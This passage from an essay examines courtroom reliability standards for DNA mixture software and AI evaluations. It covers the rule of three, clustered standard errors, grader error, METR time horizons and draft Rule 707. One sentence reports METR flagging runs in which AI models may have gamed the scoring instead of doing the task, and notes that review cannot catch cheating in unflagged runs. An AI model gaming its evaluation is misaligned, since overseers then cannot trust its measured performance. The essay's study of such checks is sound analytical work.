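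Perlin gave a second error rate that applied only to Anderson's result. He said someone who had left no DNA on the gun would have a one in 146 trillion chance of getting a ratio as high as Anderson's 11.5 trillion. TrueAllele computed this figure from its own model of the mixture, by considering every possible genotype, and not by counting errors.

Such figures are tiny because likelihood ratios average 1 across people who did not contribute to the sample. In the earlier worked example, 7 percent of the population had a genotype that could explain the chart at one locus. Each of those people would get a ratio of 1 divided by 0.07, or about 14.3, even if they had nothing to do with the sample. Everyone else would get 0. The average ratio for non-contributors is therefore 0.07 × 14.3, which is 1.

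The average is 1 for any mixture if the model is right. For a given genotype *g*, the likelihood ratio is *q*(*g*)/*p*(*g*), where *p*(*g*) is the genotype's frequency in the population and *q*(*g*) is the probability, after seeing the evidence, that the contributor has it. To average over non-contributors, we multiply each genotype's ratio by its frequency and add up the results:

Σ *p*(*g*) × *q*(*g*)/*p*(*g*) = Σ *q*(*g*) = 1

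If a fraction *f* of non-contributors get a ratio of *x* or more, they alone add at least *f* × *x* to the average. Since no ratio is negative, *f* × *x* cannot exceed 1, so *f* is at most 1/*x*. At most one non-contributor in 11.5 trillion can therefore get a ratio of 11.5 trillion or more. TrueAllele's more exact calculation gave a lower figure, one in 146 trillion.

The proof assumes the model's probabilities are correct, so it doesn't cover errors in the code or in handling the samples. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory's handling mistakes create a false match for one innocent suspect in 10,000. An innocent suspect's risk of a false match is then at least one in 10,000, however large the ratio is.

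Brann held that the one-in-146-trillion figure was not the kind of error rate this Daubert factor requires, because it concerned the strength of one defendant's result, not how often the method goes wrong in general. He agreed with Anderson that the figure came from "the same math and operation of the same program being queried", and he relied on the Virginia counts instead. On appeal, Bove cited both figures as evidence of low error rates without mentioning Brann's distinction. Brann's treatment is better than Bove's. The Virginia study had no false positives with ratios above 10,000 in about three million comparisons, which at best supports a rate below about one in a million for ratios that high.

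The *Mills* declaration allows a rough check on computed error rates. For each of the seven people TrueAllele had wrongly excluded, Perlin listed the computed chance that a true contributor would get a ratio that low, and these chances ranged from 1 in 234 down to 1 in 1.21 million. If they were correct, a group of 20 contributors would contain, on average, fewer than 0.1 people with a result at least as unlikely as 1 in 234, but this group contained seven.

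Perlin included the list to show, correctly, that the study's false exclusions were weak compared with the results for Mills. The strongest had a ratio of 1 over 3,126, while Mills's ratio for the smallest contributor to the magazine was 1 over 161 billion. But the list also suggests that TrueAllele's computed error rates are far too low for people who supplied so little DNA, which makes it hard to rely on its rate of 1 in 343 trillion for the magazine. The 20 results may not be fully independent, since some may come from the same mixtures. They also concern false exclusions, so they do not show that the figure in *Anderson* was wrong.

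### Six errors per thousand lines

Anderson's lawyers argued that TrueAllele's error rates left out operator mistakes and faults in its code. Bove answered the point about operators by noting that the Third Circuit had already accepted fingerprint comparison, which leaves more to the examiner's judgment. The defense based its argument about code on the industry average of six errors per thousand lines, but had not linked that average to Anderson's result.

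That average counts mistakes in a program's text, not wrong results, and a single mistake might distort every ratio or none. When defense counsel suggested that a coding error could affect a ratio, Perlin called this "hypothetically possible" but said that extensive testing had not produced an example. Bove concluded that the defense had offered "little more than" speculation.

He was right about the Virginia rate, because a fault that often linked strangers to mixtures would probably have shown up in three million comparisons. But the defense's point is stronger against the computed rate. If a fault produced a false match for one innocent person in a billion, the one-in-146-trillion figure would be too low by a factor of about 146,000, and no practical amount of testing would reveal the fault.

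The defense might have done better to ask which version of the software the study had used. In *Mills*, Perlin rejected the prosecutors' error rates partly because they came from a method of calculating the ratio that Cybergenetics replaced in 2014. But he had described the Virginia results to a California grand jury in December 2013, so they must predate the change too. By his own reasoning, someone should have recalculated the 0.005 percent figure before the government used it to support a newer version. The new method wrongly excluded fewer contributors, and it might also wrongly include slightly more strangers.

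### What a test with no failures can prove

An AI model that gives no harmful answers to 2,000 test questions could still have a true rate of harmful answers above zero. If each answer independently has a probability *p* of being harmful, the chance of seeing none in *n* answers is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians use 3/*n* as a 95 percent upper bound on the true rate and call this the rule of three. For 2,000 questions, the bound is about 0.15 percent.

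For 2,000 questions with no harmful answers, the bound is 0.15 percent, or about 1 in 667. If the model answers 10 million similar questions a day, the test is consistent with as many as 15,000 harmful answers a day. To support a claim of a rate below one in a million, the testers would need about three million answers with no failures. A single harmful answer in *n* questions raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

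Whether 2,000 clean answers are enough depends on what a party is trying to prove. They would be strong evidence against a claim that the model answers 5 percent of such questions harmfully, but almost no evidence that no customer ever received a harmful answer.

The rule also applies to forensic software. In *Mills*, Perlin cited a study by Georgia's state laboratory that found no false exclusions in 20 comparisons. With a sample that small, the true false exclusion rate could be as high as about 14 percent.

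METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI models can do, gives a similar figure for its own tests. It would need about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths to find the length of task that a model completes 99 percent of the time. By the rule of three, 300 successes with no failures give an upper bound of 1 percent on the failure rate. The tasks have to be varied because a set of similar tasks might leave out the type that the model fails in real use. The share of tasks that are broken or wrongly marked also has to be far below 1 percent, or even a perfect model would appear to fall short of 99 percent.

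### The margin of error in a benchmark score

A benchmark score is an estimate, because different questions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different result. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, which for a proportion *p* measured on *n* independent questions is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. In the earlier example, a model completed 12 of 200 hacking tasks, or 6 percent. The standard error is about 1.7 percentage points, and a 95 percent interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, from about 3 to 9 percent.

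The formula understates the standard error when questions come in related groups. Suppose a reading test has 1,000 questions, ten on each of 100 passages, and a model gets half of them right. The formula gives a standard error of 1.6 points. But if the model's understanding of a passage determines whether it gets all ten questions right or all ten wrong, the test has only 100 independent results, and the standard error is 5 points. In general, for groups of *m* questions, the standard error is multiplied by the square root of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *r* measures how strongly answers in the same group agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With groups of ten and an *r* of 0.3, the standard error nearly doubles.

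Standard errors that allow for such groups are called clustered. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to apply them to AI evaluations. They can be more than three times as large as the simple standard errors that evaluators usually report, according to *evalci* (2026), which introduces free software for the calculations. *evalci* also warns that if a model's answers are partly random, the scores from two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

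The same problem arises when testers run each task several times. METR runs each of its tasks six times. In one example from its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which covers tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a task that the model always passes or always fails adds almost no information. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, the correct standard error for its success rate is about twice what we would get by treating every run as independent.

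An expert who omitted these corrections would have trouble explaining why. Every method in *evalci* is decades old, and *Kumho Tire* requires experts to be as rigorous in court as specialists in their field are in their ordinary work. But many evaluators do not ordinarily report clustered errors, so an opponent would have to rely on what statisticians do, and the proponent might reply that statisticians are the wrong comparison.

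### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the grader scores every answer correctly. Suppose an AI grader flags 6 percent of a model's answers as harmful. When people checked the grader on other answers, it caught 90 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the harmless ones. If the true rate of harmful answers is *h*, the grader will flag a share of the answers equal to 0.90*h* + 0.05(1 − *h*). Setting this equal to 0.06 gives *h* = 0.01/0.85, or about 1.2 percent.

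Out of 10,000 answers, about 118 are harmful, and the grader flags 106 of them. It also flags 494 of the 9,882 harmless answers. More than four-fifths of its 600 flags are therefore wrong, even though it classifies about 95 percent of all answers correctly. The grader flags 6 percent of answers, and a plaintiff who quoted that figure as the rate of harmful answers would overstate the rate about fivefold.

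The corrected figure is very sensitive to the grader's error rates. If the grader wrongly flags 4 percent of harmless answers instead of 5, the true rate of harmful answers is 2.3 percent. If it wrongly flags 6 percent, the true rate is zero. If the 5 percent estimate came from checking 400 harmless answers, it has a margin of error of about 2 points each way, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 3.5 percent. To narrow this range, the evaluators would need people to check more of the grader's decisions on the kinds of answers the model gave in the test. Testing the model on more questions would not narrow it much.

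Finding no harmful answers is also weaker evidence when the grader misses some of them. If a grader never flags harmless answers but catches only half of the harmful ones, finding none in 2,000 answers gives an upper bound of 0.3 percent on the rate of harmful answers, twice the bound for a grader that catches them all.

METR uses AI models, keyword searches and staff to flag runs in which a model may have gamed the scoring instead of doing the task. Several people then review the flagged runs and settle the scores. This review removes false alarms, but it cannot find cheating in unflagged runs. To estimate how much cheating was missed, the reviewers would also have to check a random sample of those runs. Automatic scoring can be generous in other ways. METR has found that AI agents do substantially worse when they are scored on the quality of the whole result and not just on whether it passes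 automatic tests.

### METR's published uncertainty

METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model is expected to complete 50% of the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve that relates the model's success to how long people take on each task. It then repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data to show how much the estimate depends on the particular tasks it used.

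METR estimated a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the method's main developers wrote that he did not know whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for the next model, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the model succeeded at nearly every task in the test, which had few very long ones. By May 2026, METR was warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable on that set of tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

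METR could have had evidence that Opus 4.6 was better than Opus 4.5 even though their intervals overlap. Both models attempted many of the same tasks, and an unusually easy set would raise both scores. The uncertainty about the difference between the scores is therefore smaller than the separate intervals suggest.

Like TrueAllele's computed error rates, these intervals leave out some errors. METR's calculation treats the time a person needs for each task as known, though it often rests on a few attempts or an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, includes that uncertainty and finds intervals 14 percent wider. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If the human times were all too high or too low by as much as one person typically differs from another,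 every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10 percent in every version, so testimony about the trend would be easier to defend than testimony about a single model's horizon.

Suppose a contract required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above eight hours, and the parties disagreed about whether Opus 4.5 was over the limit. In a civil case, the developer could argue that the model was more likely than not below it, since METR's best estimate was under five hours. The other side could reply that the interval extends past 20 hours, and that if the human completion times were off by a factor of 2.3, the best estimate could be about 11 hours.

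## Who checked the method, by what standard, and who must accept it

The other three Daubert factors (peer review, controlling standards and general acceptance) depend on what people besides the testifying expert have done. They overlap because in a small field the same people may write the papers, sit on the standards committees and use the method.

### Peer review in Anderson

Only eight of the government's 42 validation studies of TrueAllele had gone through peer review, and Perlin, whose company sells the program, had co-written seven of those. Bove thought Perlin's role was "of little consequence" for admissibility because anonymous, independent scientists had refereed the papers. Anderson's lawyers could have questioned Perlin before a jury about his financial interest.

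The people who build a method usually know it best and have the most time to test it. Michael Coble, one of the experts the judge appointed in *Gissantaner*, has testified that independent researchers may be too busy with casework to spend weeks on a study. If judges disregarded every paper by a developer, few new methods would get into court.

A referee normally sees only the manuscript, and does not rerun the software or look at tests the company chose not to publish. Suppose a program fails nine validation tests in ten. A company that runs 40 tests can expect about four passes, and if it submits only those, the referees will see four sound papers. Nothing in the opinion suggests that Cybergenetics did this, but a count of refereed papers cannot rule it out the way data from every test could.

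### NIST's complaint about public data

NIST published a draft review of DNA mixture methods in June 2021, received 63 sets of comments, and published the final version in December 2024. In the review, *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024) examined 72 published studies of DNA software and 20 laboratories' summaries of their own validation work. They concluded that the public data is not detailed enough for an outsider to judge how reliable the methods are. The laboratories' summaries often gave graphs without the individual likelihood ratios, and some omitted the number of samples tested. The review lists 14 things an outsider would want to know about each comparison, including how many people had actually contributed DNA and whether the person of interest was one of them.

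Several laboratories responded to the draft by inviting the NIST team to inspect their data privately. The team declined because the public still could not check the data and would have to trust NIST instead of the laboratories.

In one study that the review cites, three laboratories ran the same 265 mixtures through the same program, and more than 92 percent of the ratios agreed to within a factor of ten. The researchers traced the larger differences to five causes and published every ratio, as other laboratories could. Results vary much more when analysts make their own choices. In a recent proficiency test on a four-person mixture, participants used several programs and different hypotheses, and assumed from three to five contributors. Their ratios ranged from 100 to 10<sup>28</sup>, and they made seven false exclusions.

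Butler and colleagues called probabilistic genotyping the best available tool for interpreting DNA mixtures. They did not conclude that the software is unreliable, but said that its use in a given case needs support from tests on known samples of similar complexity.

### How the draft helped overturn a conviction

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit decided *United States v. Jazzmon Russell* (2024) three months before the final review came out. Police had found guns in a hidden compartment of Russell's car, and an analyst used STRmix to link his DNA to them. The trial judge refused to exclude the evidence and gave no explanation, saying only that the expert "qualifies". The appeals court held that a judge must also find the testimony reliable.

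The government could still have saved the conviction by showing that the testimony was reliable or that the jury would probably have convicted without it, but the court found that it had shown neither. The court cited the NIST draft on the shortage of public data and the lack of accepted criteria for complex mixtures containing very little DNA. It also found that nobody had established at trial what share of the DNA was supposed to be Russell's, and that the laboratory appeared to have validated STRmix only for mixtures of no more than three people's DNA, though one sample had four assumed contributors. The court vacated the conviction and told the trial judge to decide whether the evidence was reliable. The opinion is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts.

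Anderson relied on *Russell*, but Bove rejected the comparison because Brann had held a hearing and NIST had deleted the passage about missing criteria from its final version. Those distinctions are fair, although the four-person sample would have been a problem in *Russell* even if NIST had written nothing.

Bove acknowledged that the final review kept the complaint about public data. He answered that outside review has never been decisive under *Daubert* and that courts look to peer review and general acceptance. But Butler and colleagues found that many of the peer-reviewed papers also omit data readers need to check their claims, so peer review does not fill the gap. Bove gave a better answer in discussing testability, where he said the government had offered Anderson a working copy of TrueAllele to test for himself.

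### Two meanings of "validation"

Bove relied on two sets of forensic standards for validating DNA software. The first is a set of 2015 guidelines from the Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods (SWGDAM), a body of about 50 laboratory scientists associated with the FBI. The second is a 2020 standard from the American National Standards Institute and a board run by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences. Anderson wanted TrueAllele to meet the standards of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) as well.

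Forensic scientists and software engineers mean different things by "validation". To a forensic scientist, it means running the program on samples of known composition. The developer often does the developmental validation, which shows that the method works in principle. Each laboratory then does an internal validation to show that the program works with the laboratory's own equipment and procedures, and to find the limits of what the program can analyze.

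Engineers verify a program by checking it against a written list of what it must do, and validate it by checking that it meets the needs of its users and others with a stake in it. For the most critical systems, they want an independent organization to do both, with its own technical staff, management and budget.

| | Forensic documents of 2015 and 2020 | IEEE 1012, the engineers' standard |
|---|---|---|
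| Main check | Results on known DNA samples | The program against its written requirements and its users' needs |
| Who does it | The developer, then each laboratory | An independent organization, for the most critical systems |
| Force | Laboratories must follow the 2015 guidelines to use the national DNA database; some hold accreditation under the 2020 standard | Voluntary for forensic software |

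Bove took no position on whether the engineers' standards would improve DNA software. The Third Circuit had once upheld testimony from an expert whose critics said his field had no measurable standards. Bove reasoned that if a dispute like that does not bar an expert, a court cannot exclude TrueAllele just because it might benefit from more standards.

This answers the claim that Rule 702 requires IEEE compliance, but it does little to show how much meeting the existing standards proves. The evidence that TrueAllele met the 2020 standard included a summary by Cybergenetics, and Anderson disputed parts of it. Bove left that dispute for cross-examination too.

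### State v. Caneiro

A New Jersey judge considered the engineers' argument in far more detail. Paul Caneiro was charged with murdering a couple and their two young children in Colts Neck in November 2018, and two laboratories had used STRmix on the evidence. The hearing took twelve days and involved twelve experts.

The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender's *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2025) argued that STRmix is safety-critical software, a term engineers use for systems such as aircraft controls, whose failure can injure or kill people. It said such software is reliable only after independent verification and validation, and that tests on known mixtures are no substitute. It added that peer-reviewed articles are not an accepted way to establish software's reliability. STRmix's co-developer, John Buckleton, testified for the prosecution but said he was willing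 to treat the program as safety-critical.

Lemieux (2025), in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, refused to require this. He wrote that no regulator treats STRmix as safety-critical and that IEEE 1012 is voluntary. He also thought a wrong DNA result, unlike a failed brake, does no immediate harm, because an expert has to explain the result, the defense can cross-examine, and a jury decides what to make of it. He saw verification as just a check that customers got the product they asked for, and dismissed it because STRmix's developers had been their own first customers and knew what they needed.

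The point about juries is hard to reconcile with the reason for the hearing, which is that jurors may not notice faults in expert evidence. Lemieux also undervalued verification. New York's FST contained a function that its published description did not mention, and comparing the code with a written specification is a direct way to find such discrepancies.

Lemieux's findings about the program itself were stronger. The defense conceded that it had found no bugs in either version of STRmix used in the case. One of its experts, Paul Martin, called the code "quite good", although he was forming a general impression rather than looking for errors. Another, Nathaniel Adams, spent three days on his review, ran into difficulties and did not ask for help. Lemieux counted these inspections as a kind of peer review, which was generous because both were partial.

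He also considered ordinary peer review. Prosecutors listed about 120 articles related to STRmix. At least one of its three main developers had co-written 95 of them, and 17 had no such co-author. Lemieux reasoned, much as Bove later would, that blind refereeing guards against the authors' interest. STRmix's 17 outside papers are still a better record than TrueAllele's one out of eight, though the STRmix list includes papers that are not validation studies.

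### Whose acceptance counts

Anderson's experts testified that computer scientists and software engineers do not generally accept TrueAllele. Bove held that their acceptance was not required because the relevant community was forensic DNA identification, just as the Third Circuit had looked to the field of forensic identification when it ruled on fingerprints. He saw no obvious limit to requiring engineers' acceptance, because scientists in nearly every field use software.

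Within the narrower community, he relied on Perlin's testimony that TrueAllele had been in use for more than 25 years, and that about 400 organizations and more than 250 criminal defense teams had used it. The last figure is the most persuasive, since defense teams don't benefit from software that wrongly includes people. But they may use it mainly when they hope it will exclude their client.

Lemieux followed *Pickett* and treated both forensic DNA analysis and computer science as relevant. But he took the software standards that mattered from a 2016 paper by a commission of the International Society for Forensic Genetics, which he described as DNA scientists' understanding of accepted software practice. Coble, a prosecution witness, had chaired the commission. Forensic geneticists therefore largely determined what computer science required, so its inclusion helped the defense less than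 it might have.

Lemieux had plenty of evidence that DNA scientists accepted software of this kind. The number of American laboratory systems using STRmix had grown from 11 in 2016 to 89, and Coble estimated that 130 or 140 of the country's 212 DNA laboratories used STRmix or a similar program. Lemieux also counted favorable rulings by other courts, which New Jersey law allows as evidence of general acceptance. Laboratories prefer software that judges have already admitted, so these two kinds of evidence are not independent.

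### State v. Lee

Fifteen months later, New Jersey's highest court limited how far courts can rely on a method's past admission. French Lee had been convicted of burglarizing a restaurant twice in September 2018, and only fingerprints linked him to the crimes. Before trial, his lawyer cited national scientific reports from 2009 and 2016 that questioned how consistently examiners judge prints. The 2016 report described two studies of examiners' accuracy, which his lawyer said showed error rates of 1 in 306 and 1 in 18. The trial judge admitted the evidence without a hearing because New Jersey courts had accepted fingerprints for more than a century and several federal courts had approved the method.

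On appeal, the State of New Jersey argued in *State's Combined Response to Amicus Briefs* (2026) that the consensus among courts "speaks volumes" and that a hearing would be a costly way to confirm what was already known. The justices unanimously disagreed, holding in *State v. French G. Lee* (Rabner, 2026) that the trial judge should have examined the evidence even though both sides had agreed that no hearing was necessary. All four federal appeals rulings that prosecutors cited predated the 2016 report, and two also predated the 2009 report. No published New Jersey decision had examined the reliability of fingerprints in depth.

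The Supreme Court of New Jersey (2026) ordered a hearing on whether fingerprint evidence is reliable, but did not find it unreliable. It recalled Carmen Messano, a retired appellate judge, to serve as special adjudicator until March 1, 2027. The adjudicator will also consider whether the evidence needs limits or new jury instructions. Lee's convictions stand for now, but cannot survive if the court concludes that the evidence is unreliable. Morgan Lewis, which represented the Innocence Project in asking for the hearing, predicts in *NJ Supreme Court Issues Landmark Decision on Reliability of Fingerprint Evidence* (2026) that courts elsewhere may reexamine fingerprint evidence. The ruling binds only New Jersey's courts. Rabner criticized the defense for seeking to exclude such long-accepted evidence without having witnesses ready.

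One of those four federal rulings was *United States v. Mitchell* (2004), the Third Circuit's fingerprint decision. Bove cited it throughout *Anderson*, including to support his narrow view of the relevant community. *Lee* does not affect *Mitchell*'s legal rules, but it shows a risk of consulting only a method's practitioners. Fingerprint examiners had accepted their own method for generations before the studies in the 2016 report tested how often they were wrong.

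*Caneiro* is consistent with *Lee*, since Lemieux cited other courts' rulings only after hearing the experts himself.

### Who checks an AI evaluation

No court appears to have applied these three factors to an AI evaluation, so what follows is inference.

Peer review of a benchmark does not cover the scores later obtained with it. A conference may accept a paper that introduces a set of tasks, and a developer may later run its new model on those tasks and publish the score in its own release report, which no outside referee has read. Creating and reviewing the benchmark resembles developmental validation, while running it on a new model resembles a laboratory's use of the method. An expert who calls a benchmark "peer-reviewed" may mean only that the paper introducing it was reviewed.

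Even peer review can miss a lot. The benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues examined had all passed review at leading AI conferences, yet barely half gave any evidence of construct validity. Bove relied on anonymous referees to answer the complaint about Perlin's authorship, so a developer with only its own release report could not give the same answer.

A developer can instead hire an outside evaluator, and the engineers' three kinds of independence are useful for judging the arrangement. Suppose the evaluator writes its own tasks and uses its own staff, but the developer pays for the work, chooses the model version, allows two weeks of access and must approve the report before publication. The evaluator has technical independence, but little managerial or financial independence. It may also hope for access to the next model, which gives it a reason to avoid antagonizing the developer.

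The evaluator's findings could still be correct. A judge who followed *Anderson* would probably treat the payment and the approval clause as matters for cross-examination. But the two-week limit may have left the evaluator with too little data to support its conclusion, which Rule 702(b) makes a question for the judge. An opponent should also ask whether the developer commissioned other evaluations and withheld the results.

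Private access makes readers trust the evaluator instead of the developer, a drawback that led the NIST team to turn down the DNA laboratories' invitation. Publishing all the tasks could ruin the test for future use, but the evaluator could keep them secret and still publish the result of every attempt, the settings, and the grader's measured error rates. Statisticians could then check the calculations.

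### Standards for AI evaluations

AI evaluation has no equivalent of the rule that laboratories must follow the SWGDAM guidelines to use the national DNA database. In January 2026, NIST published draft guidance called *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It advises evaluators to decide what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark, document how they ran it, estimate the statistical uncertainty, and make no claim broader than the results support. The guidance is voluntary and covers only tests that a computer can run and score, not studies of human users.

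Reporting standards are narrower. STREAM, proposed by a group of researchers in 2025, covers the chemical and biological tests in developers' reports. It calls for enough detail for an outsider to judge the developer's conclusion, including how the test relates to a real threat, how it was graded, how the model's capabilities were elicited, what the results were, and any comparison with humans. A report could meet the standard and still describe a poor test, though the test's faults would be easier to find.

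The 2020 forensic standard has a similar limit. Caneiro's lawyers complained that it sets no minimum level of performance, and Lemieux accepted that each laboratory's technical leader decides whether the results are good enough. But a DNA laboratory must at least have a technical leader, written procedures based on its validation data, and outside audits. Few of these controls bind an AI developer unless a statute imposes them.

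A party could still use voluntary guidance. If an expert reported a score with no margin of error, the opponent could cite the NIST draft as evidence of what careful evaluators do. Under *Anderson*, the expert could reply that failing to meet a voluntary standard is not a ground for exclusion. Under *Kumho Tire*, the omission would count more against the expert if the expert's own organization normally reports margins of error.

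### The relevant community for AI evaluations

A party offering an AI evaluation will want to define the relevant community as the people who design and run such tests, and *Anderson* supports that definition. Evaluators know about problems that outsiders may overlook, such as contamination and weak elicitation. If every neighboring field had to agree, a single objection from statisticians, psychologists or software engineers could keep out methods that developers and governments already use for serious decisions.

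An opponent will reply that many of these evaluators work for AI developers or depend on them for access, so their acceptance proves little. The opponent can cite *Caneiro* and *Pickett* for the rule that more than one field's acceptance may count, and argue that evaluation draws on older sciences. Experts on educational testing have studied for decades whether a score measures what it is said to measure, and they would give a benchmark's popularity less weight than AI researchers do.

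The better approach is to divide the expert's reasoning into steps and identify the field each step depends on. In the earlier hypothetical about a man who talked to a chatbot for a month, AI evaluators can say whether the testers ran the model properly, and statisticians can say whether the margin of error is right. But clinicians would have to judge whether a graded answer was safe for someone in a mental health crisis, and wide acceptance among engineers would not settle that question. This approach also answers Bove's worry about where to stop, because a field counts only if the expert's conclusion relies on its knowledge.

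Specialists must also accept a method for the purpose at issue. The organizations that use TrueAllele mostly use it to compare DNA profiles, as the government did against Anderson. AI developers may run a benchmark mainly to see whether a new model beats the last one, and a benchmark can be good enough for that without showing that either model is safe. A benchmark can also fall out of favor quickly, as SWE-bench Verified did less than two years after its release. A party offering a benchmark score would have to show that specialists still accept the benchmark at the time of the hearing.

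## When a program's output is offered without an expert

The experts in the DNA cases could explain their software to a judge and answer questions about it. Rule 702 sets conditions for testimony by "a witness who is qualified as an expert", so it does not clearly cover output that a party offers on paper or through an employee who knows only how to run the program.

Suppose a store's camera films a thief, and a police clerk feeds one frame to a facial-recognition program, which returns the defendant's name. If a specialist in comparing faces testified to the same match, prosecutors would have to show that the specialist's method was reliable. If the clerk just reports what appeared on the screen, prosecutors can argue that no expert has testified and that Rule 702 does not apply. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the rules, has studied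 AI evidence for three years. Its chair, Judge Furman, gave a similar example in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial-recognition system but does not know how it works.

### Authentication and reliability

Before using a recording or printout as evidence, a party has to authenticate it, which means showing that it is what the party says it is. Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is. For the output of a computer or other system, Rule 901(b)(9) lets the party describe the system and show that it "produces an accurate result". Since 2017, Rule 902(13) has let a qualified person make this showing in a written certificate, often without anyone having to testify.

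In the example of the thief, a certificate can show that the program produced this printout from this frame. But the defendant objects that the program picked the wrong man, which is an objection to its reliability. Under Rule 702, the judge would have to find it more likely than not that the method works. The official note to Rule 902(13) says that a certificate "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable".

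The phrase "produces an accurate result" in Rule 901(b)(9) makes the two questions easy to confuse. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), prosecutors used a Google Earth image, with a marker at a set of coordinates, to show that agents had arrested a man on the American side of the border. The Ninth Circuit held that the marker was not hearsay, because a program had placed it, and said that the authentication rules address the risk that a machine may malfunction. Those rules are enough for a map marker, which anyone can check against another map, but a face match is much harder to check. Edward Imwinkelried, a law professor, has called for abolishing Rule 901(b)(9), and *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines his proposal through a study of court opinions.

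Nicole Owens, a federal public defender from Idaho, told the committee at its May 2026 meeting that an exact copy of a phone's contents, such as investigators make with a product called Cellebrite, may need no expert. But if someone feeds the copy into an AI tool that infers who is close to whom, she said, the result is an opinion and judges should treat it as one. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, said that under current law a judge could admit such a conclusion through an ordinary witness without any Rule 702 scrutiny.

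### The 2025 draft and the objections to it

The committee drafted a separate Rule 707 rather than amend Rule 702, which had changed only in 2023 and applies to every kind of expert. The Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure published the draft in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2025), with comments due by February 16, 2026. The draft covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it. Such evidence would have to meet the same four requirements as expert testimony. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments".

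The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the draft as it stood, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was far too broad, since it also describes every email and fax. Others thought the exemption for simple instruments was vague.

The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) praised the draft rule's goals but argued that its text would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Parties could read a rule that sets out how to use AI output without an expert as an invitation to do so. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the draft because AI output often functions like expert testimony, according to its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*.

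A third group wanted a rule with its own vocabulary. Testimony prepared for a January 2026 hearing and published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) included the objection that the draft made judges translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit models and algorithms. The committee's reporter, Professor Daniel Capra, replied that separate standards would cause trouble whenever an expert relied on AI, because the same testimony would have to satisfy two tests. His argument is stronger, because an expert who uses a face-matching program and a clerk who prints out its answer are relying on the same method, and there is no obvious reason to judge that method differently in the two cases.

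The hardest objection to assess is that the problem barely exists. The January testimony reported finding no case in which a party had offered a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. The Justice Department, which preferred to have no Rule 707, called the problem "anticipatory" and said judges could already demand an expert under their general power to manage trials. Owens answered that federal defenders were already seeing such evidence, and the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also said it was appearing now, especially in criminal cases.

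Published opinions are a poor way to settle this, because a judge has no reason to write anything if a clerk reports a program's answer and nobody objects. Defenders have an interest in the outcome, and so does the Justice Department, since prosecutors offer much of this evidence.

### The May 2026 redraft

Capra brought three revised versions to the May meeting. The first allowed only an expert to establish that the output was reliable enough to admit. The second also required an expert at trial, so that the opponent could cross-examine one. That would have made Rule 707 almost identical to Rule 702. Members preferred the third, under which admission "ordinarily requires the proponent to provide an expert" to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In "exceptional circumstances", a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

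A rule for evidence offered to the jury without an expert can still require an expert to satisfy the judge. The expert could do so before trial, and the proponent could then show the jury the output alone. Roth assumed that the drafters chose the word "provide" so that the expert would not always have to testify in person, since experts already submit sworn statements in Daubert hearings.

This may leave the jury with output that nobody in the courtroom can defend. The draft's official note acknowledges the problem and suggests that the opponent could attack the output with reports, its own experts or examples of the system contradicting itself. It also suggests that the judge should consider telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable "simply because it was produced by a machine". Such an instruction is easy to give, but it is a weak substitute for cross-examination.

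The redraft also requires the proponent to give reasonable notice before using the evidence. Roth wanted an exception for good cause, because a defendant may not know before trial that an expert will be necessary. The rule does not cover facts that a judge can accept without proof, such as a distance on Google Maps.

The new draft replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and drops the exemption for simple instruments. Its definition comes from a 2020 statute and covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by people and make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. This clearly excludes faxes, but whether it includes DNA software is less clear. TrueAllele infers genotypes by a method its programmers specified, and lawyers could argue either way about whether a likelihood ratio is a "prediction". The Justice Department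 complained that many forensic tools combine AI with older technology, and that the department's own definition of AI is different.

### What the note would have a judge consider

The note lists five things a judge would usually consider. Judges would also consider others, and a proponent need not satisfy all five.

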